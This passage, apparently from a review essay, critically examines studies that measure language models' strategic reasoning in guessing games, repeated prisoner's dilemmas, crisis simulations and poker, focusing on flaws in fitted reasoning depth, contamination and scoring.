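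**Several models share the same top score.** In the two Bayesian games, the value 4.225 appears nine times among the scores of 16 models. This may be because each player has one option that is always better. The first row gives the row player more points than the second, whichever table applies and whatever the other player does. It gives 10 or 5 points against 7 or 3 in one table, and 8 or 6 against 5 or 2 in the other. The first column is always better for the column player.

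Everyone from level 1 upwards should therefore choose the first option, so the game can't distinguish one step of reasoning from five. If a model chooses it every time, a higher τ always fits a little better, because it implies fewer random level-0 answers. No finite value is best, so 4.225 is probably where the search stopped. The score then measures how consistently a model picks an obviously better option, which doesn't require predicting the opponent. Claude 3 Opus shares the top score in one of these games even though its γ there is 0.

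**The fitted depth does not necessarily describe how a model reasons.** o1 had the highest τ in the basic competitive game, 4.741, which suggests nearly five layers of reasoning about what the other player thinks. But in nearly all of its reasoning summaries, o1 looked for the worst payoff in each row and chose the row whose worst payoff was highest. This rule, called maximin, is much simpler and involves no prediction of what the opponent will do.

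o1's γ in that game was only 0.064, compared with 1.486 for GPT-4o. The formula multiplies γ by τ, so a high τ can partly make up for a low γ. The theory accounted for o1's answers by treating o1 as a deep reasoner whose choices hardly depend on payoffs, and the theory fitted GPT-4o's answers better.

The scores also change with details that don't affect strategy. Describing the player as a woman, with the same payoffs, raised GPT-4o's τ by about 0.27. With only 30 answers, the scores also vary by chance. A model with a 50% chance of picking a row will often pick it anywhere from 10 to 20 times in 30.

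Games played once cannot show whether a model adjusts to its opponent, because the model never learns what the other player did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. In one game, which lasted ten rounds, four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player.

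In the shared-pot game, an individual earns the most by contributing nothing. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. Teo concludes that a model's size determines its depth of reasoning, which then stays fixed during the game. However, size had no clear effect on opening contributions, while instruction tuning raised them. A one-shot game records only a model's first choice, which may thus be a poor guide to how it would play later rounds.

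### Empty answers scored as moves

Even a sound theory gives false results if the recorded moves are not the model's own. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report finding this problem in their own study, first released in March 2026, which covered 1,855 games among seven models. After going back to the transcripts, they withdrew several of the study's main results.

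The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error. In a bluffing game, each player holds a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and may challenge the other's claim. Kimi K2, a Chinese reasoning model, gave an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 turns, and GPT-5-mini did in 1,101 of 1,280. The software recorded each empty answer as a claim of 1, which made both models appear never to bluff.

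The substitute moves distorted the results of other games in different ways. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as a defection, which made Kimi K2 look hostile. In an auction, it entered the bid that game theory recommends, so a model that gave no answer looked perfectly rational. The substitutions also skewed the results of models that had answered properly, because those models won easy games against opponents whose moves the software had filled in.

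Such a fault particularly disadvantages reasoning models, so its effect could easily be mistaken for evidence that reasoning doesn't help. The same limit can't have affected Jia and colleagues' results, since their reasoning models wrote thousands of tokens per answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not re-examine that study's data.

Their warning about fitted rationality does apply to it. They used a similar formula with a single number, λ (lambda), for sensitivity to payoffs. Doubling every payoff halves λ even if the player's choices stay the same, so values from games with different stakes are not comparable. The setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words also affects λ. In Jia and colleagues' competitive games, GPT-4o's γ falls as payoffs rise, as expected, from 4.076 when the largest payoff is 3 to 1.486 when it is 10 and 0.595 when it is 20. Jia and colleagues accept that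 γ depends on the scale of the payoffs and rely on τ as their main measure. But τ and γ are fitted together, and τ is meaningless when γ is 0.

The corrected λ also varied by model and by game. Among the five models with usable answers in the bluffing game, it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 90% of valid answers were cooperative, but the corrected λ was practically 0 for every model with usable answers, so steady cooperation was again measured as indifference to payoffs.

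For the bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that assuming a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the theories they tried. GPT-4o-mini's rate depended on how the rules were worded. It bluffed on 8% of its low numbers when the prompt presented the game as a story, and on 65% to 67% when the prompt gave only the formal rules or the payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59% in every version. The versions also differed in how clearly they showed which claims were allowed, so the story itself may not have caused GPT-4o-mini's lower rate.

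### Earlier comparisons: code and conversation

Duan and colleagues had avoided fitted depths in 2024 by having models play whole games and counting the results. GTBench has ten games, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, an auction and a negotiation. Each model played 50 matches of each game, and its score was

(own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points)

The score runs from −1 to 1. In a game with only wins and losses, a score of −0.20 means winning 40% of the matches. The opponent was always GPT-3.5.

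| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chat | 70 billion | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7 billion | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek, chat | 67 billion | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek, chat | 7 billion | −0.08 |
| Llama 2, chat | 70 billion | −0.20 |

CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on code. It clearly beat a Llama 2 model twice its size, and Duan and colleagues conclude that training on code helps with strategic games. The DeepSeek results are weaker evidence for this. The small code model finished only 0.02 ahead of the large chat model, which could easily be luck over 50 matches per game, and it did worse than the large model in games without chance. All of these models also had post-training, which differed between them.

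Still, the gap between CodeLlama and Llama 2 is relevant to whether scaling alone is enough, because models learn to predict code with the same next-token objective they use for prose. If the gain came from the code, pretraining can improve strategic play without a larger model, and the kind of text matters as well as the amount. Llama 3 also did much better than Llama 2 at the same size, but Meta changed the training in many ways between the two, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

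A result in *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to count more directly against size. The paper's 2,245 test items place the model inside a social situation or a game, and cover beliefs, social norms, card games and conversation. Llama 3 scored 34.8 with 8 billion parameters and 37.3 with 70 billion, a gain of 2.5 points. The same increase in size added 12.9 points on a test of school mathematics and 13.4 on MMLU. Hou and colleagues concluded that making a model larger does little for its social intelligence.

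Their own results suggest a more cautious reading. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 52.1, nearly 15 points above the 70-billion model. In one task the model had to predict an opponent who named 50 in every round, and accuracy was 0% for the smallest Llama, 10% for the middle one and 80% for the largest. That task had only ten rounds, and the largest model belongs to a newer generation, so size may not fully explain the difference. Still, the flat scores between 8 and 70 billion parameters were clearly not the limit for this family. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 80.6, compared with 88.3 for graduate students, and did better than the students at predicting opponents over several rounds.

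## Guessing games and the risk of remembered answers

Jia and colleagues needed a statistical model to estimate depth of reasoning from 30 choices. In some guessing games, such as the two-thirds game, a single number is supposed to be enough to estimate it. But economists have written about these games for decades, so a language model may give a good number because that number appeared in its training data.

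### One request, one level

The 11-20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, makes the levels especially easy to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Someone who ignores the other player should ask for 20, so that request counts as level 0. Each higher level is the best response to the level below it.

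| Expected request of the other player | Best response | What it pays | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 39 | 1 |
| 19 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| 18 | 17 | 37 | 3 |
| 12 | 11 | 31 | 9 |
| 11 | 20 | 20 | Back to the start |

Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20 and the chain starts again. So no pair of fixed requests is a Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, the players choose at random among 15 to 20, with probabilities that make each request earn 20 on average. Asking for 19 earns an average of 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

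Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players most often asked for 17, which counts as level 3 if they started at 20 and took three steps down, but the number alone can't show how a player arrived at it. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, gave the game 1,000 times to each of eight models. Most of the models usually asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 looked like a deeper reasoner than the more advanced GPT-4 because it asked for lower numbers. According to its own explanations, though, it often chose 12, 15 or 16 because it mistakenly believed these were the highest requests sure to make a profit. Claude 3 Opus explained its high requests as a way of being fair to the other player.

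### Six models in three games

Kader and Lee released their study in December 2024 and revised it in October 2025. They compared three standard models with three reasoning models in the two-thirds game, the 11-20 game and a two-player guessing game in which each player tries to match a multiple of the other's guess.

Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of Bob's guess, while Bob may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times Ann's. A level-1 Ann assumes Bob guesses at random, which averages 300, so she guesses 150. A level-1 Bob assumes the same of Ann, whose average would be 500, so he aims for 750 but can only guess 500. A level-2 Ann expects Bob to guess 500, so she guesses 250. Each model played 16 versions with different limits and multiples.

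Kader and Lee estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps, from 100 independent sets of answers per model. They also changed the multiplier in the two-thirds game to 1/2 and 4/3.

| | Two-thirds game | Multiplier 1/2 | Multiplier 4/3 | Two-player guessing | 11-20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
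| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score for two-player guessing because they got nearly every practice question about best responses wrong. In that game and in the two-thirds game, the reasoning models generally reasoned more deeply than the standard ones, and o1-preview reasoned more deeply than people. In the 11-20 game, the difference between reasoning and standard models was much less clear, and every model had a lower τ than people.

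Small differences in this table mean little. The estimate of 0 for people in the two-thirds game comes from Nagel's students, who clearly did not all guess at random, and its margin of error reaches 1.09. A low score in the 11-20 game is ambiguous because Kader and Lee count requests below 16 as random, but a player following the equilibrium would ask for 15 a quarter of the time.

The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, but they are not evidence about the effect of model size, because the developers have not published parameter counts for these models. The Claude and Gemini pairs are also a generation apart and differ in reasoning training. Kader and Lee credit reinforcement learning that taught the models to work step by step.

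### Comparing sizes within a family

Teo came closer to testing the effect of size by giving the two-thirds game to six Qwen 2.5 models. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models tended to name lower numbers, which suggests deeper reasoning. With the 3-billion-parameter model left out, every larger model in this range named a lower number than the next smaller one at three of the five randomness settings. However, that leaves only four models, which would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

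The two exceptions show how unreliable these estimates of reasoning depth are. The 3-billion-parameter model named about 0.9 when Teo stored each parameter in 4 bits, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16 bits. By the usual interpretation, storing the parameters less precisely made a model that barely reasons about other players reason extremely deeply about them. The 32-billion-parameter model named 44.44 almost every time. That is less than one step of reasoning from 50, but the model may have taken two steps from 100, since 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100.

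In the 11-20 game, larger models made choices closer to people's. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. He measured how far a model's requests would have to move, on average, to match the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's players. The distance was 5.7 shekels for the model with 4 billion parameters, 5.2 for 8 billion, 2.0 for 14 billion and 0.6 for 32 billion.

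Size had a large effect here, but it didn't increase measured depth. People mostly ask for 17 or 18, so a distance above 5 means the two smallest models mostly asked for 11 or 12, which count as levels 9 and 8. The smallest models probably weren't reasoning nine steps ahead. The larger ones may have predicted people's choices better, and they may also have been trained on the published results. Changes such as giving the 32-billion-parameter model a personality or asking it to reason step by step moved its share of 17s by up to 44 percentage points.

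### Testing for remembered answers

Contamination is a particular risk with these games because papers and textbooks report both the equilibrium and people's usual guesses. Researchers can look for it in several ways.

The most direct way to check for remembered answers is to ask the model what it knows. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to state the rules of the two games. The models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the two-thirds game and almost never for the 11-20 game. Other researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the two-thirds game, whereas most of these models fell short in the 11-20 game. Recall is a plausible explanation for the difference. But a model may have absorbed the typical answers without being able to state the rules, and it may still work out its answer even if it can state them.

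Changing the numbers in a game can make the familiar answer wrong. If the multiplier in the two-thirds game is changed to 4/3, each step of reasoning raises the guess instead of lowering it, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9, and the equilibrium is 100. In this version, the estimated depth of reasoning fell to 0 for five of the six models. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which the guesses fall. However, people's estimated depth was only 0.36, so this version may simply be harder.

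Bin Tareaf tried a clearer reversal with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the new version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so the player should reject anything lower. Of 12 models, only a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also the only one with reasoning training, set the right threshold. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the human habit.

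The smaller model's advantage can't have come from size. But it is only one model, and the task is to compare an offer with 40, which doesn't require predicting what anyone will do.

**Disguised stories.** Researchers can also keep the payoffs and change or remove the story. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved well-known games perfectly when it saw their names. It solved only 34% of unnamed random games with two moves per player and 2% of those with five. Some of that drop is probably due to harder arithmetic, since a random game may require mixing moves in exact proportions. Fine-tuning the model on games with two or three moves raised its success on the five-move games to 61%, a gain that came from post-training with no increase in model size.

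**New structures.** The most thorough approach is to build a game whose chain of best responses the model is unlikely to have seen. Researchers can also design the game to measure depth better than many standard games do.

### Games that distinguish ten levels

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, require each level of reasoning to lead to a different move, up to the deepest level a game is meant to measure. Simple bargaining games fail this requirement by level 2. Suppose two players claim items from a pile and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims the books, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims the books again. An observer who sees a player claim the books therefore can't tell whether that player thought two steps ahead or not at all.

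In the 11–20 game, players at levels 0 to 9 each make a different request. But the game has been in print since 2012, and a model can reach any level by repeatedly subtracting one, without checking the payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the range to 50–70 and paid a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for one less.

They also invented a game called Ring 11–20, in which five players sit in a circle and each names a number from 1 to 20. A player receives her number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. If both neighbours name 20 (level 0), she should name 17 (level 1) and receive 27. The best replies at the next two levels are 14 and 11. A model that keeps subtracting three would then name 8 and receive 18, but the right answer is 18, for which she receives 21. The full sequence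 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so subtracting three gives the wrong answer from level 4 onwards.

Four models played these two games, an auction and a game about dividing a prize. The prompt told them how deeply their opponents reasoned, and they had to play one level deeper, with targets from 1 to 10.

| Exact answers when told the opponent's level | Modified 11-20 | Ring 11–20 | Auction | Dividing a prize |
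|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 91% | 86% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 89% | 71% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 41% | 54% | 49% |

Qwen and DeepSeek had no clear limit within the ten levels, while Gemma tended to fail at levels 9 and 10. Beyond level 4, Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but it consistently stopped one level too low. It may have misread the question, since its errors began with opponents at level 4, where the prompts switched from describing opponents in words to using numbered levels. The models' reasoning settings also differed, because Zhang and Sarkar requested reasoning from Qwen and Gemma but left DeepSeek and Sonnet at their providers' defaults.

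These results show that a post-trained model with 27 billion parameters can follow a chain of best responses ten steps deep in an unfamiliar game. The experiment had no base models and no two sizes from the same family, so we can't tell from it how much size contributes. The prompt also supplied the opponent's level, which players usually have to work out.

In another version the models saw 30 of the opponent's past moves instead. Accuracy stayed at 80–91% in the modified 11-20 game but fell to 55–66% in the ring game, 10–18% in the auction and below 3% in the game about dividing a prize. Zhang and Sarkar take this as a sign that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth than at reasoning from a stated one.

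The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. The opponents' past moves included some randomness, but the scoring counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent who never varies. In the auction, both players pay their bids, the higher bidder wins a prize of 12, and each player receives 6 in a tie. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. Against this opponent, a bid of 2 earns 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns 8.1, but only 2 was scored as correct. When the two players divide a prize of 20, a demand of 15 does better by the same calculation than 18, the answer scored as correct. Some of the answers marked wrong in these two games may therefore have been good play.

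### What a model expects and what it does

A poor move can come from a wrong prediction or from a poor response to a correct one. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) separated the two by comparing models' stated predictions with their choices. They tested eight models in a guessing game, the 11-20 game, and a new matrix game with six lettered moves per player and no story.

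When the prompt specified how deeply the opponent reasoned, reasoning and non-reasoning models differed clearly in how well they responded. The eight models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, so size can't explain a gap within either pair. In the guessing game, many errors were only arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10% of the right number instead of 5% often improved scores considerably.

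Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's new matrix game can't support their broad conclusion that models can respond correctly at any chosen depth. From any starting move, the game's chain of best responses reaches an equilibrium within five steps and stays there, so a level-5 player and a level-9 player make the same move. The experiment also doesn't test their claim that strategic reasoning can emerge from language-modelling objectives alone, because none of the eight models was a base model and the strongest had been trained with reinforcement learning.

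When the models could choose their own depth of reasoning, most stopped at level 3 or 4, although many could go further. Stopping there was often deliberate. In one version of the guessing game, players chose a number from 1,250 to 8,761 and aimed for 90% of the average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking sometimes reached 3,285, at level 4, and then went back to 3,650 on the grounds that most players would stop earlier. A model that always looked for the equilibrium would have no reason to return to the higher number.

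Some evidence suggests that larger models are better at connecting beliefs with choices. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models of different sizes for their beliefs, desires and intentions in the two-thirds game. In the smaller models, these were not always consistent with each other, and the models played worse.

The models' predictions also depended on whom they were told they were playing. In the standard two-thirds game, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli described the other players as people, language models, experts or copies of the model itself. On average, o3 took 2.3 steps to reach its answer against people and 9.6 against language models, on a scale that stopped at 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking went from 2.8 steps against people to 6.0 against experts, and Mistral Small, with about 24 billion parameters, went from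 2.1 to 5.8. Evidently, a model can adjust to a described opponent without being trained as a reasoning model.

A model may not need much inference to choose a number that suits its opponents. The literature on the two-thirds game describes how ordinary people and experts play, so the model could have read which number suits each group. An opponent with unusual habits would be a better test, because the model would have to infer those habits from the opponent's moves.

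## Repeated games and crisis simulations: adjusting to an opponent

A model can learn an opponent's habits only over several rounds, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard test of this. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more points within a single round, but the other player can retaliate later. Whether that threat matters depends on how long the game is likely to last.

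### When cooperating pays

Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. If the game ends after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. A player who always cooperates earns 3/p points on average. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an average of 4 + 1/p.

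| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

Always cooperating beats always defecting as long as the chance of ending is below 50%.

The best choice also depends on the opponent. Against a player that always cooperates, defecting earns 5 points every round. A player can test for such an opponent by defecting once. Against tit-for-tat, the player loses only one point by testing, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game, so the same test lowers the player's score in every later round.

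### Tournaments against classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random choice. The most elaborate, called Bayesian, assigns a probability to each of four simple strategies its opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely strategy.

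Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies of each strategy and each model. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and then the strategies with above-average scores gained copies at the expense of the rest. Before each choice, the models were given the payoffs, the chance of the game ending and the recent moves, and were asked to write a reason for their choice.

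The two newer models differed sharply in how they responded to the chance of the game ending.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini moved in the direction that was optimal according to the calculation, while GPT-4o-mini moved the other way. By the end of the 75% tournament, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection held the other 8. GPT-4o-mini had died out by the third phase. This is good evidence that Gemini took the time horizon into account. But the prompt stated the chance of ending, so Gemini was adjusting to a given rule rather than to anything it had learned about an opponent.

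The models also had different styles. In a tournament that added Claude 3 Haiku, Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each model cooperated again right after an opponent had betrayed it. Claude did so 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. These are averages over all opponents, so they don't show whether a model could tell opponents apart. A model could respond to each opponent's moves without identifying the opponent, as tit-for-tat does.

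A comparison with the Bayesian program is more informative, because that program does try to identify its opponent. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, this short program, which considers only four possibilities, did better than either language model. It grew from two copies to seven, while Gemini stayed at two and GPT-4o-mini reached three. Gemini also tended to defect occasionally, and grim trigger responded by defecting for the rest of the match.

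Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran the 10% and 25% tournaments with older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones scored higher. In the 10% tournament, Gemini's average rose from 2.54 to 2.79 points per move. Payne and Alloui-Cros expect further scaling to bring further gains, but their comparison can't support that forecast. The models differ by generation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before answering, which its predecessor was not trained to do. The newer models also played each other, and both cooperated more than their predecessors, which gives everyone more points. Each tournament ran only once.

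### Predicting a partner without adapting

A model can detect a pattern in an opponent's moves and still fail to use it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The games came from six families, all with two players and two options. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. All the models did well in games where the same outcome was best for both players and in games of the prisoner's dilemma type.

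In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. This can be correct when both players know that there are exactly ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. Neither player then has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. GPT-4 probably had not reasoned this way, though, since its play didn't change in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of the game continuing.

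GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the football fan gets 10 points and the ballet fan gets 7. If both choose ballet, the ballet fan gets 10 and the football fan gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options.

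GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds. It coordinated with the program half the time and earned 50 points, when taking turns would have earned 85. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round onwards, and from the third when it only watched the game.

Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own raised coordination from 50% to 80%, and its score, which can be calculated from the figures for its choices, rose to 71. Among 195 human participants, those who played against the version that predicted first also coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and scored higher. Sohail and colleagues later got a similar gain from GPT-4.1 in their work-and-inspection game. The parameters stayed the same in both cases, so a model's failure to adapt is weak evidence that it lacks the necessary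 ability.

These models were already old when the study appeared. *FAIRGAME* (2025) later tested newer models on the same game, and all of them coordinated better as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to perfect and GPT-4o was moderately good, but Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters remained largely uncoordinated. GPT-4's failure was therefore not a permanent limit of language models, though a very large model could still have much the same problem.

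### Twenty-one nuclear crises

A more recent experiment gave models much more to learn about each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further usually gained territory. The prompt included the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and a longer record of major betrayals.

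Payne scored the forecasts on a scale that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

| | Average error of forecasts | Forecasts within 50 points | Signals that matched actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 50% |

These forecasts are weak evidence that a model understood its opponent. The conventional options lie only about 10 points apart, so a forecast of 70 is within 50 points of nine different actions, from limited sanctions to all-out conventional war. Opponents also tend to repeat their actions, so a model's forecasts would have to be more accurate than simply predicting the same action as last turn.

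At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. In one example from *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, Claude wrote that the other side probably expected restraint because of Claude's earlier moves, and escalated to take advantage of that. Claude's opponents could see its past signals and actions, but according to Payne they did not adapt to the pattern.

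GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had learned its opponent's habits but had not allowed for the deadline, which both sides knew about. The deadline mattered because, as the calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows, a losing player has little reason to protect its reputation when the game is about to end.

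Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. In one story, the players learned that whoever struck first would probably survive. The simulation also required players to make a forecast before every action, the same step that helped GPT-4 coordinate, so it can't show whether these models would think about their opponents without being asked.

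### Poker players with and without notes

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, tried to isolate the effect of memory. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of poker together. In half of the 20 sessions, they could keep notes between hands, and in the other half they were told not to create any files. Lin and Hou graded the notes from level 0, for nothing about opponents, to level 5, for what an opponent thinks of the note's author. With notes, individual players often reached level 5, and without notes every player stayed at 0. They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind.

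The method makes this result almost inevitable, because the grades were based on the notes, and a player barred from writing them could only score 0. That player may still have reasoned about its opponents during a hand.

The evidence from the players' moves is weaker and more mixed. Players with notes followed a standard chart for opening play 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without, so the notes probably affected how they played. But of the 56 descriptions of opponents that Lin and Hou checked, only 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not reliably better than chance. The opponents may have differed little, because they were all copies of the same model. And since either all the players at a table had notes or none did, the sessions can't show whether notes help a player win.

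*Poker Arena* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. It seats up to seven different models at a table, lets them keep notes within and across sessions, and hides their identities behind aliases, so a model can't rely on what it has read about a rival.

### Do the written reasons explain the moves?

Much of the evidence that models adapt comes from their written explanations of their decisions. In the tournaments, Gemini recognized that one opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, predicted a defection, and defected. When Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of these explanations, one classified 73% as discussing the opponent and the other 86%. They disagreed because one counted only guesses about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reference to its past moves. A remark such as "they cooperated, so I will too" refers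 to a past move, but it describes tit-for-tat, which doesn't require a theory about the opponent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons models give drive their moves, and their best evidence comes from the models' mistakes. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.3. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. Expecting a longer game would explain the unusual move. But a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a calculation that supports cooperating, and a few examples can't rule this out.

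They also argue that the content of the reasons correlates with the moves. For example, both models usually cooperated less when they discussed the opponent. But an opponent that keeps defecting gives a model both more to discuss and a good reason to defect, so this correlation could arise even if the written reasons had no effect. In the crisis simulations, some of the language comes from the prompt. Gemini wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but the prompt had described the leader of one side as unpredictable.

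Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran a more direct test in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked what kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do. Its answer about the opponent generally settled before its choice of action. In one game, deleting the sentence saying that the opponent nearly always cooperated changed the model's predictions for later sentences. This is much better evidence that the written reasoning contributes to the decision.

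This doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is good. The table shows how often the model identified its opponent and what probability it gave to the best action, before and after it reasoned.

| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best action before | Best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
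| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model rarely recognized the random player or grim trigger, yet it came to favour the best action against both. Reasoning made it more likely to defect in general, which was usually the right move against four of the opponents but the wrong one against tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation. A researcher who looked only at the moves could easily mistake this general shift for adaptation to each opponent.

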